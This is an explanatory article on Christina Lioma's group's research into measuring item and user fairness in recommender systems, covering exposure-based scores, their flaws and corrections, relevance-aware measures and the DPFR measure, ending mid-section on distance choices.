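# Christina Lioma's research on fairness and bias in ranking, search and recommendation

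## What does fairness in a ranking mean, and which parts of it has Lioma studied?

Christina Lioma, a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen, works on information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and on recommender systems, which predict which films, jobs or songs a user will want and show them as a ranked list. Since 2023 Lioma has published a series of papers on how to measure whether such lists are fair, with Theresia Veronika Rampisela, Maria Maistro, Tuukka Ruotsalo and, on two of the papers, Falk Scholer. Rampisela, Lioma's doctoral student until 2025, is the first author of every paper. The group mainly studies whether the scores that researchers already use to judge a recommender's fairness are reliable.

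### How a recommender makes a list, and how researchers test it

A recommender learns from a record of what people have done. Some of that record is explicit, such as star ratings, and some is implicit, such as clicks and purchases, which are treated as signs of liking. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), the doctoral thesis that brings most of this work together, describes how the system then predicts how well every item would suit each user, sorts the items by that prediction and shows the best ones, usually leaving out whatever the user has already seen. The thesis mainly uses collaborative filtering, a family of methods that assume people with similar histories will like similar things. Researchers call the short list shown to the user the top-k, where k is the number of places, typically between 1 and 20.

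Researchers can test such a list on people, in a laboratory or on a live website, but both are slow and expensive. Most research on fair recommendation, including every experiment in Lioma's series, therefore tests offline, using an existing dataset such as a log of film ratings. The researcher splits the dataset into at least two parts, trains the recommender on one and holds back another for testing. A recommended film counts as relevant if the held-back part shows that the user watched and liked it, and usually counts as irrelevant if it has no rating there. Offline scores therefore tend to understate how good a system is, because the user might have enjoyed a film that they never came across. A random split may also let the system learn from interactions that, in real life, would not have happened yet, so recent work recommends splitting the whole dataset at a single date.

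Effectiveness means how well a list places relevant items. The simplest score is precision at k, or P@k, which Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017) define in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists* as the proportion of relevant results in the first k places. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the positions of the relevant results. It adds up a gain for each one, discounts it more the lower the result is ranked, and divides the total by the total for the ideal order.

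Suppose the held-back data contain three films that a user liked, and the recommender shows five films, with two of those three in first and fourth place. P@5 is 2/5, or 0.4. In a common version of NDCG, a relevant film in place $i$ scores $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third, 0.43 in fourth and 0.39 in fifth. This list scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. An ideal list would have all three films at the top and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.43/2.13, or 0.67. If the two films move down to fourth and fifth place, P@5 stays at 0.4 but NDCG@5 drops to 0.38.

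Both scores measure what one user gets, whereas exposure measures how often an item appears across all users' lists, sometimes with more credit for a high place. With four users, lists of two songs each and a catalogue of four songs, there are eight places to fill. If every user sees the same two songs, each of those has an exposure of four and the other two have none. An even spread would give every song two places, but users would get worse lists if they all loved the same two songs and disliked the others. For this reason, some measures of fairness to items use exposure alone and others combine it with relevance.

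### Items or users, individuals or groups

Fairness has no general definition for recommenders, and different parties want different things from a recommender. Surveys commonly classify the definitions by who should be treated fairly (the users, or the items and the people who supply them) and by whether they compare individuals or groups.

A ranking can be unfair to individual items. On a recruitment site, for example, the items are applicants and the users are recruiters. If two applicants have similar qualifications but the system ranks one near the top and the other far below, where few recruiters will look, the second may miss out on the job as a result. Similarly, an artist may lose royalties if a streaming service never recommends their song.

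Detecting unfairness to a group of items requires adding up exposure by category. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that suggests scientific papers and over-promotes those by researchers from economically developed countries, so that researchers elsewhere get less exposure.

Fairness to users is usually judged by how effective the system is for them. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) describes two users with similar past interactions, only one of whom receives relevant recommendations. This is unfairness between individual users. If a job site works well for people in their twenties and badly for people in their fifties, the unfairness is between groups.

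Individual fairness originally meant equal treatment of *similar* individuals, but there is no settled way to measure similarity, and the right measure often depends on the task. Most individual fairness scores for recommenders therefore drop the similarity condition and measure only how unequal the outcomes are across everybody. In the example of the two applicants, a score that keeps the condition would register unfairness because the system separated two equally qualified people. A score based only on exposure would register just as much unfairness if the lower-ranked applicant had no qualifications at all.

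Equal effectiveness is also an incomplete measure of fairness to users. Rampisela and colleagues, writing on responsible AI, describe a recommender that shows women only lower-paid jobs and reserves the well-paid ones for men, which may widen the gender pay gap. Effectiveness scores could miss this, because if the women in the dataset had mostly clicked on lower-paid jobs, those jobs would count as relevant to them and the list would score well. The thesis acknowledges that two groups can receive equally effective lists made up of different kinds of items, and that the lists can still reinforce a stereotype. It also cites an argument by Deldjoo and colleagues that paying customers should get better recommendations than non-paying ones, in which case equal effectiveness would be the wrong target.

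Deleting gender or ethnicity from a system's input does not make the system fair to groups defined by those attributes, because other data may implicitly carry the same information. A system can also be fair between men and women, and between age groups, yet treat a combined group, for example older women, much worse than anyone else.

### From credible search results to fair recommendations

Lioma had worked for some years on judging rankings by more than relevance. Her *Publications* page lists a 2016 study of factuality and objectivity alongside relevance in information retrieval. The 2017 paper by Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen followed, and they cited fake news as their motive. A search engine might return pages that are relevant but not credible, and no single measure scored a ranking for both relevance and credibility.

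The authors set eight requirements for such a measure. For instance, it should penalise errors near the top more than errors near the bottom, and credibility errors more when the document is highly relevant. Scores should also lie between 0 and 1, and preferably some very bad or very good ranking should be able to reach each end. The authors built two types of measure. One compares the list with two ideal orders, by relevance and by credibility, and penalises adjacent documents that are in the wrong order. If the ideal order by relevance is A, B, C and the engine returns C, A, B, then C is directly above A although it belongs two places below, which is an error of 2. A and B are in the right order and add nothing. The other type uses the documents' relevance and credibility scores directly. The authors tested both types on a small hand-labelled dataset.

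Four years later, Lioma and her co-authors showed that some of these measures were faulty. *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (Maistro, Chaves Lima and colleagues, 2021) points out that the neighbour-comparing measures can give a perfect score to a list with no relevant or credible documents, since nothing in such a list is out of order. Two of the other measures average a relevance score and a credibility score, and depending on the labels, no system may be able to reach 1 on them. Much the same fault, a best or worst score that no real output can get, became a main theme of the fairness papers.

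Maistro and colleagues proposed a replacement called TOMA (Total Order Multi-Aspect evaluation), which handles any number of qualities at once. Each document carries a label for each quality, for example "highly relevant, partially correct". Two documents are easy to order when one is at least as good as the other on every quality, but not when, for example, one is highly relevant and partially correct and the other is marginally relevant and correct. TOMA turns each combination of labels into a point in space, with the best possible combination at one corner, and orders documents by their distance from that corner. It then converts the distances into ordinary grades for use in NDCG or another standard score.

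The choice of distance is a value judgement. Chebyshev distance depends only on the quality on which a document scores worst, so when relevance and correctness have the same scale, a relevant but incorrect page counts for no more than an irrelevant one. Euclidean distance places the relevant but incorrect page above the irrelevant one. Lioma and her co-authors tested TOMA with up to five qualities on 425 sets of results that research teams had submitted to TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations, and found that it distinguished between systems better than existing measures did.

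Lioma's move to fairness came with a larger project, Algorithms, Data and Democracy. A consortium of Danish universities launched the ten-year programme in April 2021 with 100 million Danish kroner from the Villum and Velux Foundations, and Lioma leads its computer science part. In *Project hopes to ensure trust between citizens and algorithms*, the launch announcement from the university's computer science department (DIKU), Lioma says that bias cannot be kept out of data that society generates. If 90% of the doctors in the training data are men, a translation system will learn to call every doctor "he". If so, people have to check a system's output for bias, and they need measures that work to do it.

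The programme funded Rampisela's entire doctorate, which Lioma supervised with Ruotsalo and Maistro. Rampisela also spent time with Scholer's research group at RMIT University in Melbourne. The University of Copenhagen awarded the degree on 15 September 2025, according to the dissertation abstract in *SIGIR Forum* (Rampisela, 2026).

TOMA could not be used to study fairness. The 2026 paper on robustness explains that methods of this kind need a label or score for every item on every quality. A person can judge a web page's credibility by reading it, but listening to a song doesn't reveal whether the system treats it fairly, because that depends on how often the system shows it compared with all the others. Public datasets for recommendation therefore contain no fairness labels, and a fairness measure has to be calculated from all users' lists together.

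### The papers and their scope

*Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) started with the simplest case, measures based on exposure alone. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) examined measures that also account for relevance, and a longer journal article, *Relevance-aware Individual Item Fairness Measures for Recommender Systems*, added a mathematical analysis of them. Both studies found flaws in these measures. In response, *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPFR, which measures how far a recommender is from a chosen balance of fairness and relevance, and the 2026 robustness paper extends DPFR.

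Less of the work covers fairness to users. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUF, a score that weights the gap in effectiveness between two users by how similar they are. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared fairness between groups of users with fairness between individuals.

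| Paper | Published | Fairness studied |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness* | ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems, 2024 (online 2023) | Individual items, exposure only |
| *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* | SIGIR 2024 | Individual items, with relevance |
| *Relevance-aware Individual Item Fairness Measures* | ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems, 2026 (online 2025) | Individual items, with relevance |
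| *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* | WWW 2025 | Individual items, with relevance |
| *Stairway to Fairness* | RecSys 2025 | Groups of users and individual users |
| *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* | AI in Science 2025 | General guidelines drawn from earlier papers |
| *Measuring Individual User Fairness* | ECIR 2026 | Individual users |
| *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation* | Manuscript, October 2026 | Individual items, with relevance |

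The table does not include groups of items. Rampisela left them out of the thesis because other researchers had already studied them extensively in research on rankings. The thesis therefore does not address some familiar concerns, such as whether a recruitment site gives female applicants less exposure than male ones. It also excludes counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would get the same outcome if they belonged to a different group, and fairness to the people whom items are about, such as those in news stories.

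Lioma's group has mostly studied and designed fairness measures, more than 29 of them across the six papers in the thesis. It also tries methods that re-rank a finished list to make it fairer, but mainly to produce lists on which to test the measures. The group studies the recommendations a system produces, not how the system represents people internally, and mostly looks at a single moment rather than change over time. The experiments are on recommendation; web search belongs to the earlier work on credibility. Four of the thesis's six papers concern individual items, and only *Stairway to Fairness* compares groups of people.

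## Do common scores of fairness to items mean what they seem to mean?

Most scores of fairness to items range from 0 to 1 in theory. The 2023 study of exposure-only measures examined whether real recommendation lists can produce scores across that whole range, which affects how to interpret a score such as 0.2. Rampisela and colleagues collected every exposure-only measure that researchers had used for individual items up to August 2022. They count eight, or nine with a variant of the Gini index that gives more credit for high positions in a list, and they found at least one flaw in each.

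### Five ways to score exposure

If a system gives each of $m$ users a list of $k$ items from a catalogue of $n$, it has $km$ places to fill. Let $c_i$ be the number of lists in which item $i$ appears.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the items from least to most shown. With $c_{(j)}$ as the count of the item in position $j$ of that order,

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,c_{(j)}}{n\cdot km}$$

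The factor $2j-n-1$ is negative for the less-shown half of the catalogue and positive for the other half, so equal counts cancel out to 0 and concentration pushes the score up. On the other four measures, a higher score means a fairer result. The Jain index comes from research on computer networks:

$$\text{Jain}=\frac{(km)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Because it squares the counts, a few heavily shown items pull it down sharply. Entropy uses each item's share of the places, $p_i=c_i/(km)$:

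$$\text{Ent}=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Its maximum is 1 with logarithms to base $n$. Coverage, called Qualification Fairness (QF) in the study, is the fraction of the catalogue that appears in at least one list. The Fraction of Satisfied Items (FSat) is the fraction of items that appear at least $\lfloor km/n \rfloor$ times, roughly an equal share of the places.

### Scores that no list can reach

Suppose a system recommends two songs to each of two users from a catalogue of eight. It has four places to fill, so at least four songs must go unseen. The fairest result is to show four different songs once each, which gives a Gini index of (1 + 3 + 5 + 7)/32, or 0.5. The least fair is to show both users the same two songs, which gives (2 × 5 + 2 × 7)/32, or 0.75. Every possible recommendation scores from 0.5 to 0.75, so a reader who expects a fair system to score 0 would consider the best possible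 result mediocre.

Rampisela and colleagues call this non-realisability, and it affects every measure in the study. It can also arise when there are more places than items. With four places and three items, one item must appear twice, so the Gini index cannot fall below 0.17.

Their repair is to work out the best and worst reachable scores and stretch the scale to fit. For the Gini index the bounds are

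$$\text{Gini}_{\min}=\frac{(n-km \bmod n)(km \bmod n)}{kmn},\qquad \text{Gini}_{\max}=1-\frac{k}{n}$$

where $km \bmod n$ is the remainder when $km$ is divided by $n$. In the example the remainder is 4, so the formulas give 16/32 = 0.5 and 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, the same as the direct count. The corrected score is the original minus the lower bound, divided by the distance between the bounds. The table applies the same repair to the other measures, with original scores before the arrow and corrected scores after it.

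| What the two users see | Gini (lower is fairer) | Jain | Entropy | Coverage | FSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different songs | 0.50 → 0 | 0.50 → 1 | 0.67 → 1 | 0.50 → 1 | 1 |
| One song in common | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.50 | 1 |
| The same two songs | 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.33 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 | 1 |

The corrected scores agree on the best and worst cases but not on the one between them. Sharing one song puts the system halfway between best and worst by coverage and entropy, but three-quarters of the way to worst by the Gini index. The correction makes the end points meaningful, but a score of 0.5 on one measure still does not mean the same thing as 0.5 on another.

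FSat is 1 in every row because of a separate flaw, which the authors call always-fair. An equal share here is 4/8 of an appearance, which rounds down to 0, so even songs that nobody sees count as satisfied. This happens whenever there are fewer places than items. The authors could not fix it without changing what "satisfied" means.

Entropy has a more basic problem. If no list contains an item, that item has $p_i=0$, and the formula as written gives no score because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The paper's fix is to sum over only the items that the system recommended, which has the same effect as the usual convention of treating $0\log 0$ as 0. The entropy scores in the table include this fix.

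Coverage ignores how often each item appears. If three users each get two recommendations from a catalogue of five items, coverage is 0.6 whether three items appear twice each or appear three times, twice and once. The paper's solution is to use the Jain index instead, which gives 0.6 for the even case and 0.51 for the uneven one (the paper has these two numbers the wrong way round).

The last flaw is in Violation of Coverage Disparity (VoCD), which compares the exposure of similar items. Which pairs count as similar can depend on how the items are represented, and in one example the same lists score either 0.5 or a perfect 0 as a result. The authors found no fix for this. They also could not fix non-realisability in VoCD or in two measures that compare exposure with a random ranking, because no formula is known for the best and worst lists.

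### The same measures on real data

The authors then computed the measures for seven recommenders on six datasets of music, films, books and Amazon products, with ten recommended items per user. The recommenders ranged from neural networks to a simple one that gives everyone the most popular items.

On the music dataset, Lastfm, the popularity recommender showed only 27 of 2,823 items to 1,859 users. Its Gini index was 0.995, about as unfair as possible. But it scored 0.00097 on II-D and 0.00067 on AI-D, two measures based on a random ranking, where 0 is perfectly fair. All seven recommenders also had exactly the same II-D score, because II-D adds up squared differences for each user and item separately. Since every user's list has one item in each place, the total never changes. Wu and colleagues, who adapted both measures to recommendation, rescaled the results afterwards, so the main risk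 is misreading the raw scores.

The correction made little difference to the Gini index on data of this size. For MultiVAE, a neural network and the fairest recommender on Lastfm, the score went from 0.781 to 0.775. With 2,823 items and ten recommendations per user, the uncorrected index can already range from 0.04 to 0.996. The correction matters more in small catalogues. If an insurer recommends ten of 20 products to each customer, the worst possible uncorrected score is only 0.5.

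Much larger gaps remain between measures. The same MultiVAE lists scored 0.13 on the Jain index, 0.23 on FSat, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on corrected entropy, so they could seem very unfair or fairly fair depending on the measure. The contrast was sharper in a test on artificial data, where 1,000 users started with the same ten items, which were gradually replaced with items that nobody had seen. When nine of the ten places held new items and one item still appeared in every list, coverage and entropy were about 0.9, while the Jain index was still close to 0.

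The measures agreed much better on which recommender was fairer. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Excluding VoCD and II-D, which cannot rank anything, τ between the fairness measures was 0.81 to 1 on the film dataset and 0.71 to 1 on Lastfm. For VoCD, it fell as low as 0.43. The corrected scores always gave the same order as the originals, because stretching a scale does not reorder the systems on it. However, the comparison covered only seven recommenders, and none of the correlations remained significant under the strictest corrections for multiple testing.

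### Should every item get equal exposure?

All these measures reward an even spread of exposure. One objection is that items differ in merit. Rampisela gives the example of blockbusters and niche films. A system that pushes niche films on the general audience will score better on exposure by showing people films they don't want. A blockbuster may deserve more exposure because more people would enjoy it.

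The group's experiments show that making exposure more even across items can make recommendations less effective. On Lastfm, re-ranking the NCL recommender's lists to favour rarely shown items lowered the Gini index from 0.87 to 0.73, but NDCG fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Choosing a different recommender reduced NDCG much less. In the 2023 study, MultiVAE had a Gini index of 0.78 and an NDCG of 0.219, compared with 0.88 and 0.223 for BPR, the most effective recommender.

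Lioma and her co-authors present equal exposure as one of two definitions of fairness in use, without claiming that it is the right goal. The other definition is that exposure should follow relevance. Equal exposure gives every item a chance to be seen, but they note that relevant recommendations may be unable to reach maximum fairness under it. A measure of inequality can be accurate even when some inequality is justified, but distinguishing deserved gaps in exposure from undeserved ones requires a measure that includes relevance.

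### Two measures that include relevance

The 2024 paper on relevance-aware measures and the later journal article by Rampisela, Maistro, Ruotsalo, Scholer and Lioma cover nine of them, counting variants. Inequity of Amortized Attention (IAA) is among the simplest. For one list per user, it is

$$\text{IAA}(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i-r_i|$$

averaged over all users. Here $r_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is relevant to the user and 0 if not, and $e_i$ is its exposure, which drops evenly from 1 in first place to 0 in last place and is 0 for everything outside the list. A score of 0 is meant to be perfectly fair.

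If a user likes five films in a catalogue of 1,000 and gets a list of ten that contains none of them, each of the five contributes a difference of 1, and the ten irrelevant films on the list contribute 5 in total. The sum is 10, so IAA is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This score looks almost perfect, although the list is the worst possible. The best list, with all five films at the top, scores 0.002. Both scores are low because nearly all of the catalogue is irrelevant to the user and absent from the list, so those films add nothing to the sum but increase the number it is divided by.

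IAA also gives an item in last place no more exposure than one the user never sees, and it has no score for lists of one item. Lioma and her co-authors changed the exposure weights so that an item in last place gets some exposure, then rescaled each user's score between the best and worst lists for that user. In the film example, the best and worst lists now score 0 and 1.

Saito and Joachims introduced Item Better-Off (IBO), the proportion of items whose impact is at least 10% higher than it would be under random ranking. Item Worse-Off (IWO) is the proportion whose impact is at least 10% lower. An item's impact is the sum of 1/position over the lists of users who find it relevant.

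Suppose there are four songs and two users, each user's list has two places, and both users like a certain song. A random ranking would give that song an average impact of 2 × (1 + 1/2)/4, or 0.75. If the recommender puts it first for one user and leaves it out for the other, its impact is 1 and it is better off. If it appears only once, in second place, its impact is 0.5 and it is worse off.

The threshold is much lower in a large catalogue, because a random ranking would hardly ever show a given item. With Lastfm's 2,823 items and ten places in the ranking, an item liked by up to about 87 users passes if it appears just once, in tenth place, for one of them. IBO is then close to a count of items that reached at least one interested user, and an item can be "better off" even if almost none of the users who would want it see it.

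The original formula divides by the random impact, which is 0 for an item that is relevant to nobody in the test data. All four datasets in the journal article contained such items, so the original IBO and IWO were undefined for every recommender. Lioma and her co-authors removed those items and rewrote the comparison without a division. The corrected IBO ranged from 0.01 to 0.29.

### Contradictory and compressed scores

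The journal article compares four recommenders, each with and without re-ranking, on data about music, beauty products, videos and films. The nine measures fall into groups that often give conflicting results.

| Measure | What it compares | Ranks recommenders most like |
|---|---|---|
| IAA | Each item's exposure and relevance, user by user | Effectiveness scores |
| Hellinger Distance | The spread of relevance and of likely user interactions | Effectiveness scores |
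| II-F | Each item's exposure and an ideal exposure, user by user | Effectiveness scores |
| AI-F | The same as II-F, but averaged over users first | Exposure-only scores |
| Mean Max Envy | An item's impact now and after a swap of exposure with another item | Exposure-only scores |
| Individual Fairness Disparity (two versions) | Pairs of items, by exposure combined with relevance | Exposure-only scores, weakly on two datasets |
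| IBO and IWO | An item's impact and its impact under a random ranking | Neither consistently |

Kendall's τ between effectiveness scores and each of IAA, Hellinger Distance and II-F ranged from 0.57 to 1. Those three measures always correlated negatively with Individual Fairness Disparity, with τ from −0.29 to −1, where −1 means a completely reversed ranking. The correlation between IBO and effectiveness ranged from −0.64 to 0.77, depending on the dataset.

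The reversals occur because IAA and II-F are best when the list holds as many relevant items as possible, while Individual Fairness Disparity is best when the list holds as few as possible. Relevant items that are all left out have equal exposure, so a system could get a perfect Individual Fairness Disparity score by showing none of them.

IAA agreed with effectiveness because the experiments gave each user only one list. The measure was designed for a series of rankings, in which equally relevant items can alternate at the top. With only one list per user, the fairest list by IAA was the most effective one. The results are a good reason not to use IAA on single lists, but they do not test it on the series of rankings it was designed for.

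Compression of the scores into a narrow range was as serious a problem as disagreement. On the film dataset, the original IAA was 0.008 or 0.009 for all eight sets of lists, and the original II-F was near 0. The corrected versions of both were between 0.83 and 0.91, so the same recommenders appeared almost perfectly fair on the original scores and very unfair on the corrected ones. Even on lists deliberately built to be as unfair as possible, the original IAA, II-F and Individual Fairness Disparity never exceeded 0.25. Similarly, in the October 2026 paper on robustness, Rampisela and colleagues report an IAA of 0.007 for each of 16 sets of lists on one dataset, although the Gini index for those lists was between 0.91 and 0.99.

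Unlike the repairs to exposure-only measures, these corrections sometimes changed the order of the recommenders, because they rescale each user's score before averaging. Correcting IAA and II-F left the order unchanged on three datasets, but not on the beauty products. After one version of Individual Fairness Disparity was corrected, a different recommender usually scored best. Its original formula assigned exposure to items outside the list, so a list of one item got the same score as a list of 20. The rescaling applies only when each user gets one list and each item is either relevant or not.

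A deeper problem, which has no fix, is that most of these measures depend on whether items outside the list are relevant, and the data seldom include that information. In one of the paper's examples, a user sees two relevant items from a catalogue of five, and nobody knows whether the user would like the other three. The original IAA is 0.2 if those three are irrelevant and 0.8 if they are relevant. The usual assumption that unrated items are irrelevant also weakens the argument from merit in practice, because a measure that allots exposure by recorded relevance can count past neglect as a lack of merit.

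### Which measure to use

For exposure alone, Rampisela and colleagues advise using the original measures only to compare systems. To judge how close a system is to the best or worst possible result, they recommend their corrected versions of the Jain index, coverage, entropy, the Gini index and FSat, though FSat is unsuitable whenever there are fewer places than items. They advise against using VoCD, II-D and AI-D at all. They also warn against calling a system fair or unfair based on a corrected score alone, because the corrected measures still use different scales. A corrected Gini index of 0.3 shows how far the lists are from an even spread, but no threshold separates fair from unfair.

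When relevance matters too, the 2024 paper recommends measuring it separately from fairness, for example by reporting NDCG beside a corrected Gini index. Rampisela and colleagues advise caution with the relevance-aware measures because they give contradictory results and their scores fall within a small range. The journal article repaired part of the range problem but still found no measure that reliably reflects both effectiveness and evenness of exposure.

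Someone who thinks exposure should follow merit could dispute that standard. They would consider a blockbuster's large share of exposure fair, so they would have no reason to expect a good measure to agree with the Gini index. Low agreement with exposure-only scores is a fault in a measure only if an even spread is part of the goal. The compressed scales, the missing scores and the reward for hiding relevant items are faults under either view. Reporting separate scores for fairness and effectiveness avoids these faults, but doesn't settle which system to choose when one is fairer and the other more effective. The group later designed DPFR for that choice.

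## Which new measures did the group propose, and do they work better?

The group has proposed two measures. DPFR (Distance to Pareto Frontier) combines relevance and item fairness in one score, and PUF (Pairwise User unFairness) measures fairness to individual users. Both fill a gap, but each also has some of the faults the group found in older measures.

### How DPFR works

Averaging a relevance score and a fairness score, the simplest way to combine them, can favour a recommender that does very well on one and badly on the other. Rampisela and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary recommenders in the 2025 paper that introduced DPFR.

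| Recommender | Relevance | Fairness | Average (higher is better) | DPFR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.376 |

Averaging favours A despite its low relevance, while DPFR favours C, which is closest to a point where relevance and fairness are both 0.766. That point is the middle of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither fairness nor relevance can rise without the other falling.

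The calculation has four steps:

1. An algorithm uses the held-back test data to build the most relevant lists possible. If a user likes more items than the list can hold, it picks the ones with the least exposure so far. If a user likes too few, it fills the remaining places with rarely shown items.
2. The algorithm takes the item that appears most often and replaces it in one user's list with an item that nobody has seen or, once those run out, with the least-shown item. It looks first for a user who would like the replacement, then for one who has the overexposed item near the bottom of the list. It records relevance and fairness after every swap and stops when exposure is about as even as it can be.
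3. The evaluator chooses a reference point on the resulting curve with a weight, $\alpha$. A value of 0 selects the most relevant end, 1 selects the fairest end and 0.5 selects the point halfway along the curve.
4. DPFR is the straight-line distance from the recommender's scores to that point. For relevance $r$ and fairness $f$, and a reference point $(r^*, f^*)$,

$$\text{DPFR}=\sqrt{(r-r^*)^2+(f-f^*)^2}$$

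Suppose two users each get two songs from a catalogue of four, and both like only songs 1 and 2. Showing both users those two songs maximises relevance, with a precision of 1 and a Jain index of 0.5. Replacing song 2 with song 3 for one user lowers precision to 0.75 and raises the Jain index to 0.67. Also replacing that user's song 1 with song 4 lowers precision to 0.5 and raises the Jain index to 1, because all four songs now get equal exposure. The frontier has these three points, and $\alpha$ = 0.5 selects the middle one. A recommender that shows both users songs 1 and 3 has a precision of 0.5 and a Jain index of 0.5, so its DPFR is 0.30.

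The same example shows a weakness in DPFR. A recommender that shows both users songs 1 and 2 is just as fair as that one, twice as relevant, and on the frontier, yet its DPFR is also 0.30. Despite its name, DPFR measures the distance to one chosen point on the frontier, so exceeding that point worsens a recommender's score as much as falling short of it by the same amount. In the paper's example, A could improve its score from 0.582 to 0.566 by becoming less fair.

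### What re-ranking did to the lists

To test DPFR, Rampisela and colleagues needed lists with different balances of fairness and relevance. They trained four recommenders on six datasets (music, beauty products, videos, jokes and two collections of film ratings) and re-ranked each recommender's top 25 items in three ways. Counting the original order as well, this gave 16 sets of ten-item lists per dataset. Other researchers developed the re-ranking methods, but these experiments are the group's main work on making recommendations fairer.

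Borda Count gives each item points for its place in the original list and more points if the system rarely shows it. COMBMNZ combines the same two considerations but uses scores instead of places. Greedy Substitution, which the group modified to run faster, swaps the most-shown items for the least-shown ones. It starts with the swaps that reduce predicted relevance the least and changes at most a quarter of the recommendations.

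The table gives results from the 2026 robustness study by Rampisela and colleagues, with NDCG first (higher is more effective) and the Gini index second (lower is fairer).

| Dataset and recommender | No re-ranking | Borda Count | COMBMNZ | Greedy Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, NCL | 0.261 / 0.872 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.115 / 0.728 | 0.252 / 0.840 |
| Jokes, MultiVAE | 0.525 / 0.738 | 0.350 / 0.506 | 0.265 / 0.520 | 0.524 / 0.735 |
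| Films (smaller set), NCL | 0.167 / 0.969 | 0.123 / 0.936 | 0.100 / 0.930 | 0.164 / 0.963 |
| Videos, ItemKNN | 0.009 / 0.472 | 0.011 / 0.235 | 0.010 / 0.442 | 0.009 / 0.397 |

Greedy Substitution reduced relevance only a little, but it usually improved fairness only a little too. On the music data, Borda Count achieved most of COMBMNZ's gain in fairness and lost less relevance. On the jokes, it did better than COMBMNZ on both fairness and relevance. On the videos, it improved both, though ItemKNN's lists there had almost no relevance to begin with.

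The authors call the effect on relevance reasonable because the best recommender's NDCG never fell by more than 0.26. But the relative losses were large. COMBMNZ removed more than half of the NDCG on music and about half on jokes. The most relevant of the 16 sets of lists was not the fairest in any of the six datasets.

### How DPFR compares with older scores

DPFR needs one relevance score and one fairness score. Of the 30 pairs the group tried, 12 gave a usable frontier on every dataset. Each of these pairs combines precision, recall, NDCG or MAP (mean average precision, which also rewards relevant items near the top) with the Jain index, entropy or the Gini index. The other pairs gave a frontier with no trade-off between the two scores on at least one dataset.

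Across the 12 pairs, the lists that scored best on DPFR were never the best by relevance, and about half the time they were not the best by fairness either. Averaging gave a different winner from DPFR in 29% of cases, with a high of 58% on music and none on beauty products, where all the recommenders were about equally poor on relevance.

The older relevance-aware measures agreed less with DPFR. On the videos, Kendall's τ between DPFR and both IAA and II-F was between −0.62 and −0.35. AI-F came closest to DPFR overall, but its agreement varied by dataset. With DPFR based on NDCG and entropy, τ was 0.9 on the beauty products and only 0.07 on music.

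Disagreement with DPFR counts against another score only if DPFR is right. As the 2025 paper notes, the older measures were not designed to match scores such as NDCG and Gini. As an outside check, the 2026 study used two simple counts, how many relevant items and how many different items were recommended. In four of the six datasets, averaging more often had the stronger correlation with these counts, positive or negative. The authors conclude that averaging leans more towards one aspect, usually fairness, because fairness scores vary more between recommenders. This is plausible, but a score could also correlate weakly with both counts because it measures neither well.

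They also built 11 artificial sets of lists per dataset, ranging from fully relevant to fully irrelevant. On these, DPFR and averaging produced different winners in 74% of cases. Some of this disagreement may be due to DPFR's penalty for exceeding the reference point, since the first artificial set always has the highest possible relevance.

DPFR still requires choosing a fairness score, and the choice can change which recommender does best. On music, with NDCG as the relevance score, the best lists came from NCL with Borda Count when the fairness score was the Jain index, NCL with Greedy Substitution when it was entropy, and MultiVAE with Greedy Substitution when it was the Gini index. DPFR scores can also be very close together. On the larger film dataset, with NDCG and Gini, all 16 were between 1.095 and 1.144. An algorithm that already knows which items are relevant builds the frontier,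 and real recommenders are far from it, so large differences between them can look small.

### Is the frontier right, and who chooses the point on it?

Rampisela and colleagues described DPFR in 2025 as "provenly optimal". The 2026 study is more cautious, saying that the algorithm aims for Pareto-optimal lists and that nobody can reasonably verify that its frontier always matches the true one. Even for one user and a catalogue of 100 jokes, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

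The authors therefore checked cases small enough for a computer to try every combination, with two to five users, four or five items and lists of three. They drew 100 such samples from each dataset and measured the average distance from the algorithm's points to the nearest true ones. The distance was zero in at least 93% of the samples from every dataset, and the largest was 0.122. A distance of zero shows only that every point the algorithm found is on the true frontier, though the authors treat it as an exact match. The algorithm could still have missed other points, which might move the middle of the curve. The check also covered only one pair of scores, NDCG and entropy.

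The type of distance matters more than it might seem. Manhattan distance adds the two gaps instead of squaring them, so if a recommender is below the reference point on both scores, its distance is

$$(r^*-r)+(f^*-f)=(r^*+f^*)-(r+f)$$

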